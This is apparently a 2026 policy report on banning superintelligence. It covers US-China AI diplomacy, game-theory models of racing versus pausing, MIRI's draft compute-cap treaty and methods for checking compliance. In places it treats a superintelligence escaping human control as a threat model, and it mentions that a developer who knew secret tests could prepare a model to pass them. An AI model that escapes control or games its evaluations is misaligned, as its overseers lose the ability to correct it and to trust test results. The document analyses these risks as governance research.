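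Countries that play no part in making chips can still close their markets. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. Suppose, using invented figures, a company sells $20 billion a year in the coalition's countries and expects them to shut it out for five years, which would cost it $100 billion. If it believes it has a 20% chance of building a superintelligence worth $1 trillion, the expected value is $200 billion, so exclusion won't deter it. This suggests that closing markets would enforce safety standards better than it would enforce a ban, because meeting the standards costs a company less than losing the sales. Voters in the coalition would also have to give up products that many of them use every day.

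Some governments have more direct power over AI development than their size suggests. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British ban would stop some of a leading developer's work, at least until Google moved it abroad. Other countries could refuse to host data centres for companies that are trying to build superintelligence. No single measure would be decisive, but together they could put states that stay outside a treaty at a disadvantage, which the nuclear ban never did.

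### What leaders asked for at the United Nations

So far hardly any governments are asking for a ban. Aguirre's summary of the opening week of the General Assembly in September 2026 describes a declaration by 22 countries, or 11% of the UN's membership, that AI must stay under human control. Finland and Norway led the declaration. António Guterres, the outgoing secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing". Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman and Amodei told the Security Council they wanted international cooperation, common standards for testing models, and better disclosure of incidents.

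Aguirre called this inspiring but asked for practical steps, including a halt to AI systems that improve themselves. Such a halt would nearly amount to a ban if self-improvement is the only fast route to superintelligence. The leaders themselves asked for less than Aguirre did. They wanted AI kept under human control, a goal that a company can claim to share while it builds a superintelligence.

An essay in Persuasion in June 2026 called for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. If the essay is right that a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives, a treaty that left out the country building the superintelligence would protect nobody, not even its own members. A draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore starts with the United States and China.

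### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing called them an "AI Dialogue". In the official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the next exchange was to take place "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one. In both versions, the governments promise a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

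It is unclear whether that exchange took place. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but accounts of the summit don't mention a separate session of the dialogue. Perhaps the two governments count the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

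Xi told Trump that they should coordinate to guard against AI's risks and keep it always under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the same summit to oppose global rules that could stifle AI, and that the Chinese foreign ministry's account names no specific safety mechanism the two agreed on. Xi's words are more promising for a treaty than Trump's, but he risks little by saying them while Trump is refusing one.

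The most concrete result was an agreement on military AI, which Bessent describes in two ways in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that the agreement covers only "major" operations. A drone attack on a single truck would fall under the first description but probably not the second. Two days after the summit, the United States still declined to commit to a binding treaty in Geneva.

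Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the two countries can use the channel, both governments must require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks the channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into computers in the other country. A working channel would at least give officials on both sides practice in sharing bad news about their own laboratories, which a ban would also require.

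Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the United States and China can agree on. He argues that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Bessent similarly said, a day after returning from Shenzhen, that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

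## When it would pay a state to keep to a ban

Bessent assumes that China will keep building dangerous models. Many opponents of a ban go further and argue that each country would do better to race even if the other stopped. In their view, racing keeps America from losing if China races and lets America win if China holds back. Chinese leaders can reason the same way, so both countries would race, and a treaty between them would last only until one saw a chance to break it.

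If that is right, a popular majority could win elections, and even get a treaty signed, without getting a ban that states keep to. Game theorists have tested the argument by assigning a value to each outcome for a government. Whether a government would do better by keeping to a ban depends mostly on how bad its leaders think losing control of a superintelligence would be.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

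The opponents' argument describes a prisoner's dilemma, a game that two mathematicians at the research organisation RAND devised in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does. So they betray each other, and both spend longer in prison than if they had kept silent.

A trust game is often called a stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who expects his partner to stay wants to stay too, because half a stag is better than a rabbit. If he expects his partner to leave, he is better off catching a rabbit. The hunt can therefore end with both hunters staying or both chasing rabbits, depending on what each expects the other to do.

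If a state knew that its rival was keeping to a ban, it would still race in a prisoner's dilemma but would keep to the ban in a trust game. In both games, the two states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, so proving that a race would be terrible for everyone is not enough to show that a ban would hold.

### A model of a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate when a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors, including Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which launched the Statement on Superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. But the formulas are in an appendix, so anyone can check whether the conclusions follow from the assumptions.

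In the model, two states each decide once whether to race or to pause. Five quantities determine the result:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is zero when the two states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely scores 1 and its rival scores 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything.
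- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. Both states score −C if the winner loses control.
- The uncertainty, σ, is how easily the weaker state could win anyway.
- The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, which leaves a 15% risk of catastrophe.

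The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers put the chance of a disaster on that scale at 10% or more.

The leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% at parity. A state that races while its rival pauses gains speed worth 1 − s, or 0.15, on the capability scale. If the two are level and σ is 0.1, the racing state wins 82% of the time. With W = 1 and C = 1, racing against a pausing rival is therefore worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1), or about 0.57. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.50. The other scores follow in the same way:

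| Cost of lost control | Choice | Score if the rival pauses | Score if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| C = 1 | Race | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| C = 3 | Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| C = 3 | Race | 0.33 | −0.03 |

When C is 1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 3, a state does better by racing only if its rival races, so they are in a trust game.

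Two thresholds mark where a level state's best choice changes. It will pause alongside a pausing rival once C exceeds W(1 − e^(−(1−s)/σ)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1. It will pause even if its rival races once C exceeds sW(e^((1−s)/σ) − 1) / (2(1 − s)) − 1. With W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If the winner's advantage is only 0.7, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. (The paper contains the formulas and some graphs but not these values. They and the other worked figures for this model are own arithmetic.)

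A state should therefore join a mutual pause if it thinks catastrophe would be about twice as bad as victory would be good, but would need to think it nine times as bad to pause alone. Because of this difference, each government's decision depends heavily on what it expects the other to do.

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible results into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The table shows which values of C lead to each world, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1:

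| Leader's chance if both choose alike | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Δ = 0) | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 73% (Δ = 0.1) | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88% (Δ = 0.2) | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

A mutual pause requires a higher C when one state has a modest lead than when the two are level. The state that is behind would probably lose if both paused, so it gives up less by gambling. This is discouraging if McGuire is right that China is close behind the United States.

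More uncertainty makes pausing more attractive. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the thresholds for level states fall to about 0.8 for pausing together and 2.2 for pausing alone. The paper describes σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in its formulas one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects which one does. A state gains less by cutting corners when luck matters more.

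### A pause that somebody still wins

The model's mutual pause is much more attractive than a lasting ban would be, because states that pause can still build a superintelligence. One of them eventually wins, with no risk of catastrophe, whereas nobody would win under a lasting ban. The model's pause might describe a short halt after which researchers solved the safety problem completely.

Suppose that living under a lasting ban is worth no more to a state than losing safely, which scores 1 − W. A state that breaks the ban while its rival obeys has no competitor and will win, scoring 0.85 − 0.15C. A state should therefore keep to the ban if C is at least (0.85 − (1 − W)) / 0.15. With W = 1, the threshold rises from about 1.6 to about 5.7. With W = 0.7, it rises from about 0.8 to about 3.7. These figures are also this report's own arithmetic, not results from the paper.

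With W = 1, the states would sign such a ban only if C exceeded about 2.8, because below that both would prefer an open race. Between 2.8 and 5.7 they would sign it and then want to cheat, which is the prisoner's dilemma that opponents of a ban describe.

Holding back alone would never pay, however high C was. If the rival is going to build a superintelligence anyway, the risk of catastrophe is 15% whoever wins, and a state that joins the race at least has a chance of winning. (That would change if a second racer made the race more dangerous, which it well might.)

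The 5.7 threshold rests on the harsh assumption, made by setting W = 1, that a world without superintelligence is no better than one under a rival's superintelligence. Few governments would see it that way. If a ban is worth 0.5, halfway between winning and losing, the threshold falls to about 2.3. More generally, at a 15% risk, keeping to the ban is worthwhile only if catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as far below the ban in value as victory is above it.

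*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, reaches the same rule using a model that treats mutual restraint as a real ban under which nobody builds anything. In this model, restraint is stable at a 10% risk of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, but at a 1% risk doom has to be 99 times as bad.

The post's author finds even 99 plausible, since doom would probably mean extinction. One commenter objects that the gain from winning might be just as large, and that a superintelligence could let a leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. No calculation can show how Trump or Xi would weigh those outcomes, and nobody appears to have asked them.

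### How sure a state has to be

Even a state that would keep to a ban if its rival did may break it if it suspects the rival of cheating. How confident it must be that the rival is complying depends on C. The figures below, again calculated for this report, assume that the states are evenly matched, W = 1, the risk is 15%, a ban is worth no more than losing safely, and a state would discover its rival's cheating only when it was too late to respond.

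| Cost of lost control | Confidence needed that the rival is complying |
|---|---|
| 6 | 89% |
| 7 | 68% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 17% |

A government that only slightly prefers the ban needs to be almost certain that its rival is complying, while one that is terrified of losing control can keep to the ban with much more doubt. Greater fear can therefore partly make up for weaker inspections, and vice versa. Without intrusive checks, a government is unlikely ever to be 89% sure that its rival has no secret programme, but 40% is a much easier standard to meet.

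*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example in which even a government that takes extinction seriously decides to build superintelligence. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. It therefore takes the smaller risk and builds. An agreement would change that decision only if it convinced the United States that the chance of China building a superintelligence was below 10%.

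### Two earlier kinds of race

Other models show how much Roussel and colleagues' result depends on letting states pause. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets teams choose only how much safety to give up. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its probability of causing a disaster is one minus its safety level.

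Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 50% chance of disaster when two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster, and capability and safety matter equally. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. With two teams that consider each other's success only half as bad as a disaster, the chance is zero.

In that model, a disaster can't be worse for a team than its worst possible defeat, which amounts to setting C at zero. Evenly matched states in Roussel and colleagues' newer model would also race if C were zero and the winner took everything, so the two models are consistent. Restraint becomes stable in the newer model because it allows extinction to be worse than losing to China, and it is hard to dispute that it would be.

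Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know about each other's capabilities. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Teams cut corners when they learn that a rival is close behind. An inspector's job under a ban would be to confirm that the rival had stopped, so this finding is not an argument against inspections.

RAND published its own model in December 2025. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Suppose that arriving first is worth 100 and arriving second is worth 20. If a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of arriving first from 50% to 80%, it gains 0.3 × 80, or 24. When the shared cost of a risky system is below 24, the countries are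 in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 24, they are in a coordination game, which is the same as a trust game. (The numbers are invented, but the rule is RAND's.)

Both countries are building general intelligence whichever pace they choose, so the model is closer to a test of mandatory standards than of a ban. Its most useful result for a ban is about timing. Abraham and colleagues extend the game over many rounds. General intelligence might arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn something from their weaker AI.

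If the shared cost in the example is 10, accelerating alone still gains a country 14. When the chance of arrival is 10% per round, the country will keep to the baseline pace if doing so earns it about 1.6 more per round than accelerating would (14 × 0.1 / 0.9). When the chance is 50%, that figure rises to 14. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while the technology is some way off, which supports seeking an agreement early. But the slower pace must earn the country more until the technology arrives, and a country would normally expect to earn more by accelerating alone.

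A later RAND model, presented in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also includes risks that build up as development continues, such as misuse and the spread of the technology. Root concludes that these risks could create the conditions for cooperation against that spread.

### When the prize is also the danger

In most models, the benefit of winning the race to superintelligence and the risk of catastrophe are separate numbers. Katzke and Futerman argue that the two rise together, so the large benefit usually given as a reason to race is also a reason not to.

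The reason to break a ban is that the first country with a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If AI improved gradually, rival countries could keep pace or intervene before the advantage became decisive. The advantage therefore requires a sudden leap, which would leave engineers very little time to work out how to control the new system. A system that could defeat the Chinese army could also threaten the country that built it.

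They add two other dangers of racing. The first is that a rival that sees such a leap coming may risk a war to prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on their work, warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. The second is that whoever controlled a superintelligence could also dominate their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

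Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust game if there is a "non-negligible" probability of any of these outcomes. That is too quick. A small risk can be worth taking for a large enough prize, as the LessWrong post's figures show. Much of their argument also compares a mutual race with mutual restraint, and states prefer restraint in that comparison even in a prisoner's dilemma. (Their payoff table doesn't help, because two of its entries seem to be swapped. As it stands, holding back would be the best choice whatever the rival did.)

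The argument about concentrated power is also weaker as a prediction that states would keep to a ban than as a warning. Voters have good reason to fear a president with a superintelligence, but a president might find the prospect appealing.

### The case for racing

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known arguments for racing, in an essay that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes at length. He thinks any government that understands superintelligence well enough to fear it will also understand that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. He expects arms control to be "extremely unstable" in a close race, because a country that broke the agreement could gain a decisive advantage before others responded.

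The post also quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and its enemies hold back because they expect retaliation. But people who fear superintelligence think that building it is itself the dangerous act. A country that has obeyed a ban also has nothing to retaliate with if a rival secretly builds superintelligence, so Ash thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

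The 50% threshold is correct only if doom is as bad as victory is good. For anyone who thinks doom is nine times as bad, a 10% chance of doom is enough. But the rest of Ash's argument holds. In the version of the model with a lasting ban, no level of fear makes it worthwhile to hold back while a rival races, and a state whose rival cheats has no second chance. Supporters of a ban can't answer this by describing the danger more vividly, so they need a way to catch cheating early.

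The case for racing also depends on W being large. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that leads in AI last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If rivals could match a superintelligence as quickly, building it first would be worth much less, and so would cheating on a ban. Aschenbrenner could reply that leads are short now because progress is gradual, and that an intelligence explosion would turn a lead of months into a permanent one. We can't tell from data on today's chatbots which of them is right.

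Officials' beliefs about W may matter more than its true value. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government after artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though this would bypass the government's normal procedures.

Most of these models leave out a government's option to limit the harm from losing the race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States prepare to avoid disaster whoever gets ahead, by becoming more resilient and learning to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. This strategy doesn't aim to win the race or slow it down, but a country that could survive coming second would have a lower W. If such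 preparations reduced W from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for keeping to a lasting ban would fall from about 5.7 to 3.7, so defences against a rival's AI might make a ban easier to keep.

### What voters can change

Public opinion appears nowhere in these formulas, but it can affect two of the numbers that leaders put into them.

C. Roussel and colleagues argue that since 2023 governments have come to see losing control of AI as more harmful, which makes a moratorium more plausible. They point to polls, to the 28 countries that warned of catastrophic risks at Britain's Bletchley Park summit, and to Joe Biden's order that AI developers share safety test results with the government. But Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and has continued to resist binding rules while American voters have become more worried about AI, so a government doesn't automatically come to share its voters' fears.

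The other number is how much political support a leader would gain or lose at home by racing or holding back. Suppose that breaking a lasting ban would lose a leader support worth 0.3 of a safe win. With W = 1, the threshold would fall from 5.7 to about 3.7. If voters instead rewarded the leader by the same amount for pulling ahead of China, it would rise to about 7.7. (Both results are this report's own arithmetic, and nobody has measured the 0.3.) Political support may influence leaders more than the risk of catastrophe does, because they would feel the change at the next election, while a catastrophe might come after they had left office. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the American election cycle can favour short-term decisions that conflict with the country's long-term interest.

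But American voters can impose that penalty only on their own government. If it made the United States hold back while China's leaders still preferred to race, the result would be Subversion rather than a ban. In the version with a lasting ban, the United States would then have been better off racing too.

American opinion could influence China indirectly, because in a trust game China also has to judge how likely the United States is to comply. Katzke and Futerman describe a public promise as a fairly weak commitment, since a state that breaks it loses only credibility. A law like the Sanders-Casar bill would be harder to break quietly, especially if most voters supported it. Even Chinese leaders who cared nothing for American voters could then be more confident that American companies had stopped. They would be less reassured if they expected the law to be repealed after the next election.

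## How compliance could be checked

A government that only slightly prefers a lasting ban to a race has to be about 89% sure that its rival is complying, while one that is much more afraid of losing control needs to be only 40% sure. To provide that confidence, most proposals would have inspectors track the computing power that training requires. Searching for the superintelligence itself can't provide it, because a trained model is a computer file that someone could carry out of a building in a bag.

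### Why proposals count chips

Developers build AI from data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but computing power depends on chips, which somebody has to make, ship, house and cool. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, adds that the supply of chips is finite, so the more of them inspectors can account for, the fewer remain for a secret project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) bases its framework on the idea that if a country can show that all its large-scale AI computing went into permitted work, none of it can have gone into a forbidden training run.

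Large clusters of chips are also conspicuous. Their size is usually measured in Nvidia H100 chips, which draw 700 watts each. A cluster of 100,000 needs 70 megawatts before cooling and costs about $3 billion at 2025 prices. The chips come from the same few companies that could in theory cut off the world's supply. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think only two or three factories run the manufacturing process behind most AI chips (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

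Computing power, though, is not a very good proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but they limit compute because nobody can reliably predict a system's capabilities before training it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses compute limits, because the science of AI safety is too immature for a treaty to demand proof of safety. A compute cap will therefore forbid some harmless models, and it could permit a dangerous one.

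### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning any AI system trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and regulating those above 10²¹. Countries would report their own large stocks of chips, protect whistleblowers, and meet every year to review the cap, since better algorithms would make it too high. But the proposal left the agency that would check those reports to be negotiated later.

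In November 2025 the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft that keeps the 10²⁴ cap and adds a system for checking it. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, set these limits:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit its code and data beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It may use only methods from an approved list.
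- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
- Further training of a model that already existed when the agreement began is illegal above 10²³.

A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The United States and China would supervise that body through an Executive Council, which other countries could later join, and each member could veto its decisions.

The cap is far below the current frontier. It is a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill and about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceed it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another model above the cap. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes a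 model dangerous, and to leave a margin for better algorithms.

Many people who tell pollsters that they want superintelligence banned would be content to see ordinary AI improve. But MIRI's team had to forbid much weaker systems to make their ban checkable, so their draft resembles a ban on anything more powerful than today's AI. Only 21% of American voters preferred that kind of ban to mandatory standards.

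### Registering the chips

Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters on their territory and submit a register listing the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. New chips would stay under observation from the factory to the data centre, and countries outside the agreement would normally get none.

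Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the limits, and judge how hard they would be to find:

| Size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Possibly quite hard |
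| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Challenging |

The weak point is in the middle of the table. A cluster of 1,000 chips could break the cap in 12 days, and nobody is sure that a foreign intelligence service would notice it. The table's times are optimistic because they assume that the chips run efficiently throughout. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 chips in somewhat under two months, about three times as long as the same assumptions imply. Even so, that run used three times the computation the future cap would allow, on a cluster that foreign intelligence services may or may not have been able to detect.

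The draft is inconsistent about the smallest clusters. Its text requires a full register within 120 days, but according to an appendix, authorities will need until the second year to register clusters near the 16-chip limit. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a powerful home charger for an electric car, so authorities couldn't find them by their electricity use. The delay is probably tolerable, at least with today's algorithms, because a cluster that small would take two years to reach the cap.

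### Inspections and the veto over them

Inspectors who know where the chips are would still have to check how they are used, because running an existing model for customers, which the draft allows, uses the same chips as training a new one. With the algorithms of 2025, however, training needs much faster connections between chips. Inspectors could therefore fit slower cables, so that a cluster could still run models for customers but could hardly train a large one. They could also install cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

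The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected secret sites a year in each country. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. A large data centre can't be emptied unnoticed in a day, though there may be time to delete files.

A more serious problem is that the Executive Council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues presumably accept the consensus rule because neither government would sign without a veto. A refusal would be some evidence of a violation, since a country with nothing to hide has some reason to let inspectors in, but it wouldn't be proof.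 Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security services protected him.

### How better algorithms erode a cap

A fixed cap on training compute gets weaker every year, because developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that the number of operations needed has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. After three more years at that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ × 3³, or 2.7 × 10²⁵, today. That is more than the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4.

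Progress could be faster than the historical average, particularly if AI helps with the research. At an assumed sixfold improvement in efficiency each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would be equivalent to a run of 10²⁴ × 6³, or about 2.2 × 10²⁶, operations today. That is roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-4. Inspectors could still truthfully report full compliance, because the run would be within the unchanged cap.

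The technical body could keep lowering the limits for a time, but not indefinitely. To hold capability constant for three years at the slower rate, it would have to divide both limits by 27. The cap would fall to 3.7 × 10²² operations, and the largest unregistered cluster would fall from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one. Inspectors would then be looking for single computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

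The steady rate also averages over sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of about 7.2 on its own, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention could make a cap obsolete before the signatories could revise it.

These calculations may exaggerate the danger somewhat. An efficiency gain measured in very large runs may be smaller in runs under the cap, and part of the past progress came from experiments on large clusters, which the treaty would stop. But even if the cap cut yearly progress from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, a legal run would be worth 3.4 times as much after three years and about 58 times as much after ten, and Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades.

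### Limits on research

The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods that spread training over many small sites, more efficient AI chips, and advances in manufacturing them. Officials would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Countries would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing the banned research. Applied work on medical diagnosis, robots or climate models would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

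The limits on publishing research are probably the hardest part of the draft to defend in a democracy. A mathematician who found a way to halve the cost of training a language model could go to prison for putting it on her website, even though the discovery might save electricity and let a poor university train its own models. Some safety research would also be at risk, because understanding how a model works can reveal how to improve it. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear information secret as soon as anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether that law is compatible with free speech.

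Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but consider it necessary here because a limit on computing power alone would let AI keep improving through better algorithms. Their argument is hard to reject for a ban that must last decades. It is much weaker for a ban of two or three years, which could tolerate some algorithmic progress and so could spare researchers most of these restrictions.

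Checking the research limits would mean watching people. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. How intrusive this is depends on how many people it covers:

- Probably only hundreds of people are critical to building the most advanced models.
- The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff.
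- The main AI conferences attract about 70,000 people.
- Several million people, perhaps tens of millions, have basic technical knowledge of AI.

Governments could track the leading few thousand AI researchers, much as they track nuclear weapons scientists, but they could not track millions. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI unnoticed. A ban on publishing would also remove a useful source of information. Chinese and American laboratories now publish enough for each government to estimate how good the other side's algorithms are. Under the treaty, a lack of papers could mean that the other side was complying or that it was working in secret.

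### Whistleblowers and violations

A secret project large enough to matter would need engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might object. The draft treaty would forbid governments from punishing people who report violations in good faith, cancel any contract that required their silence, and offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues expect people to come forward because a country would sign such a treaty only if fear of AI was already widespread.

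That is plausible, but whistleblowers' protection would be uneven. An American engineer could go to a newspaper or a member of Congress, while a Chinese engineer would have to get abroad first, and no treaty clause can guarantee that. American officials might therefore learn less from whistleblowers than Chinese officials would. The draft doesn't offer rewards, and leaving them out might help, because governments could see them as payment for betraying one's country.

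A country that suspected a violation could demand an explanation. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The Executive Council could then require more monitoring, take chips away or call for sanctions. The draft allows members to sabotage or attack the project as a last resort, whether or not the country responsible had signed. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice but would have to give up or disable its large clusters as it left.

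### How ready the methods are

None of these methods is enough alone. Using the assessments by Harack and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues, the main ones compare roughly as follows:

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness in 2026 | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity data | Sites with about 10,000 chips or more | In use | Little that it couldn't already see |
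| Sales and shipping records | Chips missing from declared sites | Usable, with gaps for chips already sold | Who owns how much computing power |
| Inspectors in data centres | Whether declared chips are present, and roughly what they do | Quick to start, given access | Locations, layouts, possibly trade or military secrets |
| Confidential computing | Which program ran on which data | Available on some chips | Little, unless someone breaks the protection |
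| Devices on network cables | What passes between declared chips | Needs development, perhaps only months for a first version | Little, if the design works |
| New functions inside chips | Where a chip is and what work it does | Two to five years, then years to replace old chips | Little in theory, but hidden functions are hard to rule out |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites and banned research | Quick to start, but unreliable | Anything the person knows |

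The methods that work today reveal either too little or too much. Satellite images can show a large building but not which program is running inside it. An inspector could find out, but might also learn how a company trains its models or how an army uses them. Harack and colleagues call this the tradeoff between transparency and security, and consider it one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal system for checking compliance.

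Confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips, including Nvidia's, partly solves this problem. It lets a program run on data without revealing the data to anyone. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the nonprofit OpenMined and the UK's AI Security Institute, in which each side had data it wanted to keep from the other. Both could read the program beforehand, and afterwards each saw only the result. Harack thinks people could already use the approach widely for commercial models. But he warns against trusting these chips with state secrets, because their designers were protecting business customers, not defending against the United States or China.

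For those, Harack and colleagues propose a more elaborate system. While a data centre runs, trusted equipment produces short codes, called cryptographic commitments, that identify the programs and data without revealing them. The owner later takes copies of the programs and data to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. A computer there checks that the copies match the codes, so the owner can't substitute innocent ones. It then runs the other country's tests on them and releases only the verdict. The tests also stay secret, because a developer who knew them could prepare a model to pass. Nobody has built such a data centre, and agreeing on a site might take as long as the engineering.

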